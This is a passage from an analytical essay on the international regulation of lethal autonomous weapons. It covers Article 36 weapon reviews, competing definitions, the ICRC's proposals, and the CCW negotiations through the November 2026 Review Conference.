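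Participants in the Sydney meeting would have found all of this familiar. Sanders and Copeland had recommended in 2020 that a weapon be reviewed task by task, and the purpose of the meeting was to exchange practices. But the study's 18 points summarized what states had been telling the GGE since 2013, so the GGE's paragraph would probably resemble them even if no delegate had read the study. Australia also had another way to influence the GGE. Before the Sydney meeting, it and five other governments had brought a revised joint document to the March session, as Article 36 reported. The paragraph's qualification, "taking into account existing capacities and capabilities", also fits a concern like Sri Lanka's better than anything particular to the Queensland group.

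Under the rolling text of December 2025, states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. Modification was one of the group's six themes, but the text more closely matches a recommendation from the ICRC. At a consultation in 2024, the ICRC recommended concentrating on changes to a system's function or effects, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The ICRC had also been advising states on legal reviews since long before the Queensland study.

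Liivoja's article traces the GGE's influence on national practice. He does not claim that the research group wrote the GGE's language. While the talks went on, Estonia and Finland formalised their review procedures, France issued instructions for reviewers, and Britain and Australia convened expert meetings. Liivoja warns that it is hard to tell whether the talks caused these developments or only coincided with them.

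The GGE's latest wording may create new work for reviewers. Its report, adopted on 4 September 2026, characterises an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", where the rolling text had called them "functionally integrated". The chair said that the meaning was the same, but Aurel Sari disagrees in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the law journal blog EJIL: Talk!. Sensors and data systems in a military network can work with a weapon without being built into it, so Article 36 might now require states to review equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon. In 2020, Sanders and Copeland had proposed a narrower test, in which reviewers would examine the parts that enable autonomous operation and engage humanitarian law, and consider other parts only as far as they enable or restrict those. This would keep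 reviews manageable, but if the parts of a network change roles from one attack to the next, reviewers might not know in advance which ones meet the test.

### Objections to relying on reviews

Liivoja concedes that only a few states appear to carry out legal reviews, and that fewer have published any. He also concedes that each state applies its own reading of the law, which affects the results. Two countries could test the same drone, get the same error rate and reach opposite conclusions about its legality, and nobody could overrule either.

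The campaign organisation Article 36 (2016) complained, more damagingly, that reviewers can keep to explicit existing bans and neglect wider humanitarian concerns, and that there was a lack of evidence that reviews had ever stopped a state from adopting a problematic weapon. This lack of evidence is only weak evidence that reviews are ineffective, because a state that abandons or redesigns a weapon after a bad review has little reason to announce it. But the same secrecy prevents defenders of reviews from pointing to successes.

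A weapon can also pass legal review and still do serious harm. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, published by the University of Pennsylvania's research centre Perry World House, gives the example of Lavender and Gospel, two systems in the debate over Gaza that generate targeting data. Either could in principle satisfy a review under Article 36, because the problem lies less in their design than in how people use them, at great speed and scale. Copeland's functional step would address some of this, since it covers the intended use and the degree of human control, but it would not prevent a commander from ignoring the conditions on that use.

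Goussac and Liivoja accept much of the criticism. In their 2026 article they call legal reviews "essential but insufficient". Reviews are essential because the law requires them and because military AI, unlike nuclear and chemical weapons, has no international inspectors. A state can reassure others by explaining when it reviews weapons and against what standards, while keeping the results of particular reviews secret.

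That reassurance is limited, because an outsider who knows the procedure still cannot tell whether a reviewer was lenient. The 2024 meeting also brought together what its report called "like-minded States", which needed less reassurance about each other than about countries that did not attend.

Liivoja has a more convincing reply to those who see legal reviews as a way of avoiding new rules. If states banned unpredictable autonomous weapons, each country would still need a legal review to decide whether a given weapon was unpredictable, so the ban would have little effect without competent reviewers.

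A legal review applies whatever law exists. Goussac and Liivoja acknowledge that reviewers, however good they are, cannot decide on behalf of all states how much human involvement the law should require or which uses of military AI should be off-limits.

The passage on legal reviews in the GGE's rolling text uses the word "should". Reaching Critical Will reported that a few participants objected to this at a consultation in early 2026, arguing that legal reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations. An obligation to review would add little for parties to Additional Protocol I, because Article 36 already binds them. It would matter most for states outside the protocol, and only if the GGE's text became a binding instrument that they chose to join.

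## A new treaty or existing law: what the group's members argued

According to SIPRI, states have disagreed since the GGE began about whether autonomous weapons need new rules, possibly in a new CCW protocol, or whether existing law is enough. In practice they have had four options.

- *A binding instrument.* States that join would take on new legal duties, such as never using an autonomous weapon against people.
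- *A non-binding instrument.* A code of conduct or political declaration could contain the same sentence, but a state that ignored it would break a promise and not a treaty.
- *Clarification.* States would write down how the present law applies, for example that a commander must limit how long a weapon searches for targets.
- *Nothing new.* Each state would go on applying humanitarian law and reviewing its own weapons.

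The options overlap, because a binding protocol could consist largely of clarifications. For years the GGE's mandate let states avoid choosing. Under a 2023 decision, the GGE was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). Delegations that wanted a treaty and those that wanted a handbook could therefore edit the same rolling text, and agreement on each passage was provisional until they had agreed on everything. By the GGE's last session in 2026, states also had draft articles and proposed protocols to consider, as Thibodeau (2026) explained in *Expert Backgrounder*.

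### One munition, four definitions

The University of Queensland group published an explainer, *Autonomous weapon systems*, on 2 October 2020. It has no named author and refers to "our research group", which makes it the nearest thing to a common position. It neither supports nor opposes a treaty.

The group argued that states' failure to agree on definitions was holding the debate back, a weaker claim than that states cannot regulate what they have not defined. A landmine is a physical object that an inspector can examine, but autonomy is a function that similar-looking weapons may have to different degrees, and it can depend on how an army uses them. The group also suspected that some definitions had been chosen because of the regulation they would lead to.

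One of the group's examples, the Israeli-made Harpy, shows how much depends on the wording. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area looking for a target. Its operators launch it from behind the battle zone, and it then searches for radar signals and attacks their source without further instructions.

The American definition in the explainer describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Harpy meets this definition, and the close-in guns that have defended ships and bases against incoming missiles for decades might too.

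By contrast, the group concluded that no existing weapon met China's 2018 criteria and that none was likely to in the foreseeable future, so a ban based on them would have had nothing to prohibit. The criteria include lethality, no human control during the entire task, no way to stop the weapon, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn that takes the weapon beyond what people expected. A munition that looks for radar signals and dives on their source, for example, does not learn in this way, and is hard to call indiscriminate because it seeks one kind of target.

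The rolling text of December 2025 is much closer to the American approach. In it, the GGE on LAWS describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The Harpy's seeker and warhead are parts of one aircraft, so it fits this description.

In the version the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026, the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", according to Aurel Sari's article for EJIL: Talk!. The Harpy probably still qualifies, since a warhead that destroys a radar station can kill its crew. But a government could argue that its munition attacks equipment and that any deaths are incidental, and that argument would be easier to make if the radar had no crew. In 2020 the Queensland group had raised a related objection to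 the word "lethal", which it thought confused autonomy with the separate matter of whether a weapon kills.

Liivoja returned to the subject in "Words (don't come easy): characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems". According to the University of Queensland, the law blog Opinio Juris published it on 5 October 2026, the same day as an introduction by Liivoja and four colleagues to a symposium on the GGE.

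The group was right that definitions mattered, but it seems to have overestimated how much they would hinder agreement. In 2020 it called the prospects of meaningful consensus "increasingly bleak" and thought that even a non-binding code would require agreement on the basic concepts. Six years later states agreed on a characterisation of the weapons, but they still could not agree to negotiate a treaty. The ICRC (2026) had called the characterisation in the July draft workable and principled. Sari describes the adopted report as a significant diplomatic breakthrough but doubts that the wording settles much.

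### Who has to obey the law

Critics often say that autonomous weapons are illegal in themselves because a machine cannot tell civilians from soldiers or judge proportionality. In the explainer, the Queensland group replied that this treats the weapon as if it were a combatant, though nobody expects an artillery shell to understand proportionality. The group read the law as leaving the duties with the people who plan and decide on an attack, who must consider the weapon's expected behaviour when they choose it.

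Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues, including McFarland and McKenzie, argue that the law requires users to be reasonably confident about how an autonomous weapon will operate before they deploy it. This puts a heavy burden on whoever launches the weapon. Suppose a commander wants to send a radar-seeking munition over a district with a civilian airport, but does not know whether it can tell the airport's radar from an air-defence battery's. On this view, the commander may not launch it there, and cannot excuse the launch afterwards by claiming not to have understood the software.

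McFarland's 2022 article *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, which the University of Queensland lists among the group's papers, examines how little human involvement the law allows. The 2020 explainer sets a modest minimum, which is that operators must decide when and where to activate the weapon, and with what goal. Combined with the duty of reasonable confidence, this makes the decision before launch the one that matters legally, and does not require a person to approve each target.

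Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that existing law fails for autonomous weapons because it governs human decisions and these weapons act without them. He describes an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years before he wrote, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the area selected for such an attack, "we know everything will be dead". Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that machines of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

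The Bakhmut attack is less of a problem for the Queensland view than it seems, because a person chose the field. If that person expected everything in it to die, existing law already addressed the possibility that civilians might be there. A weapon that adapts during its mission is a much harder case, because it may change the behaviour on which the commander's confidence at launch was based. The duty of reasonable confidence would seem to rule out some of these weapons, but two careful commanders could disagree about which ones.

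The attack is also relevant to the group's objection to the phrase "killer robots". The group called it emotive and technically inaccurate, since armies do not use autonomous technology only for killing and not every such weapon is a robot. It thought that campaigners used the phrase to support the regulation they preferred. The objection is reasonable as a point about vocabulary, but the group also wrote that fears of killer robots "running amok" were unrealistic given the technology of 2020. This reassurance has held up poorly. The drones at Bakhmut did not run amok, but they found and killed people whom no one had individually chosen.

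### Humanitarian arguments on both sides

Natalia Jevglevskaja and Liivoja addressed the moral side of the dispute in a 2021 book chapter on humanitarian arguments for arms control. In a companion piece, *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, they pointed out that supporters and opponents of a ban both appeal to humanitarian concerns. They wrote that the GGE had given limited attention to the possible benefits of autonomous functions.

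A munition that waits for one radar to switch on might spare a neighbourhood that an artillery barrage would have flattened, and states should count that benefit. But the benefit depends on what the army would otherwise have done. If it would not have fired at all without the new weapon, the weapon has spared nobody. Greater accuracy also does not answer people who object to a machine selecting a human being as its target at all.

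The ICRC (2026) has built its proposal around that objection. In its August working paper on a binding instrument, it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature. A tank meets that test, but a school occupied by soldiers is a military objective only because of its current use, which a sensor may not be able to detect. An army could still use a Harpy against an air-defence radar under these rules, so the proposal is much narrower than a ban on autonomous weapons.

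There are strong practical reasons to treat people differently from tanks. Unlike a tank, a soldier can become an unlawful target within seconds, by being wounded or surrendering, and a farmer carrying a tool can look like a fighter carrying a rifle. A machine that attacks people has to detect injury and surrender, and distinguish civilians from fighters, every time.

In its 2020 explainer, written well before the working paper, the Queensland group partly addressed this issue. It said that the difference between weapons used against people and weapons used against objects was not significant for legal analysis. This is mostly right as a description of existing law, since armies may attack enemy soldiers as well as enemy tanks, but it does not answer the ICRC, which wants states to change the law.

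In a 2024 article for the Lieber Institute, Liivoja made a different criticism of the ICRC, writing that its advocacy of new arms controls appeared to have overshadowed its role as guardian of the law of armed conflict more generally. The concern is reasonable, because an organisation that dwells on the limits of legal reviews may give states less help in carrying them out. But it concerns the ICRC's priorities, and the ICRC could accept it and still be right about weapons that target people.

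Human Rights Watch has argued that a court might convict neither the commander nor the programmer after an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. Liivoja told the Australian Parliament that the state would still be responsible. The victims' government could then demand reparation, but this would be little comfort to a family that wanted somebody tried.

Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who has led much of his country's work for a treaty, argues that states have less and less time to agree on rules before the weapons spread. The Queensland group accepted much of this premise in 2020, when it wrote that the technology was developing faster than efforts to regulate it. It proposed a continuing dialogue between lawyers, policymakers and the people who design weapons. This could work well in a country like Australia, where those people already talk to each other, but it does nothing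 about a rival government that has no interest in taking part.

The campaign organisation Article 36 objected that the GGE's 2023 rule against weapons that states cannot use lawfully was circular. Liivoja viewed the GGE more favourably. In the 2024 article, he described "notable, albeit incremental, progress" and wrote that many states agreed on the risks and on many of the measures to reduce them. He also valued the 2023 report's passage on legal reviews because it discussed what a reviewer should consider. These points are a decent defence of the report as a whole, but Article 36 was right that its central rule was circular.

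### Liivoja's views in 2024 and 2026

In the same article, Liivoja argued that new regulation and legal reviews do not contradict each other, since even a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would depend on reviewers to apply it. Liivoja compared autonomous weapons with anti-personnel mines, which the Ottawa Convention bans. A mine is a simple device and the convention defines it concisely, so even basic legal advice at the time of purchase might be enough to keep a state within the law, but the predictability of an autonomous weapon would be harder to judge.

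This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a treaty would make reviews unnecessary, but it doesn't settle the main dispute, which is whether there should be a ban. Supporters and opponents of a ban can both accept the argument and want reviews.

Liivoja examined predictability in an article for the *Australian Army Journal*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The GGE had repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but failed to agree. Liivoja traces how the term went from a technical description to a proposed standard, and distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Roughly, a radar-seeking munition is technically predictable if it performs as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if the commander can foresee what it will do in a particular attack,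 when the enemy may have switched off every radar.

The article gives two reasons for a predictability standard. It has a basis in existing humanitarian law, and engineers can assess it. The difficulties are that the term is open-ended, that its criteria are hard to set in advance, that armies want to be unpredictable to their enemies, and that predictability is hard to separate from reliability, traceability and explainability. Liivoja concludes that any future instrument should spell out what predictability requires and not simply adopt the word.

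This continues the group's 2020 complaint that states were debating terms they had not defined. The 2020 explainer was pessimistic about whether states would agree on anything, whereas in the 2026 article Liivoja advises the people drafting a text. Giving this advice does not commit Liivoja to a binding instrument, since a voluntary code could define predictability too. But it fits badly with the view that states need nothing new, because drafters would have much less to spell out if existing law already made clear to commanders how predictable a weapon has to be.

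Opinio Juris also published Liivoja's "Crunch time for the discussion about autonomous weapons" on 27 August 2026, days before the GGE's final session of the year. It is unconfirmed whether that piece or "Words (don't come easy)" argued for or against a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's chair presented the September report to the committee preparing the Review Conference, according to a United Nations transcript. The CCW's states then had to decide what to do with the elements they had agreed on. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggested that a large majority supported a treaty. The CCW has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), though some of the 98 states may be outside it. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted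 66 parties among the states ready to negotiate on the GGE's text.

Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). He reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with clear majority support, and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's main provisions were in square brackets, which usually mark wording that states have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Another heavily qualified sentence suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

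That sentence shows how similar the options had become. Delegations were discussing a treaty that would mostly have clarified existing law, so a lawyer who thought that law broadly adequate could have supported it without much discomfort. The United States and Russia kept pushing to weaken the text, by Løvold's account, and the majority kept making concessions. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

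According to Løvold's report, states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", though this wording has not been confirmed against the UN's official text of the mandate. If the quotation is exact, the GGE's task has advanced slightly, from formulating a set of elements to producing the instrument itself. The work runs until 2028, and the conference left the GGE to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞. Any state that opposes a treaty can block that recommendation.

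Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law blog on 3 December, renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel systems. Supporters could write such a ban into a separate treaty without Russian or American consent, but neither country would be bound unless it joined.
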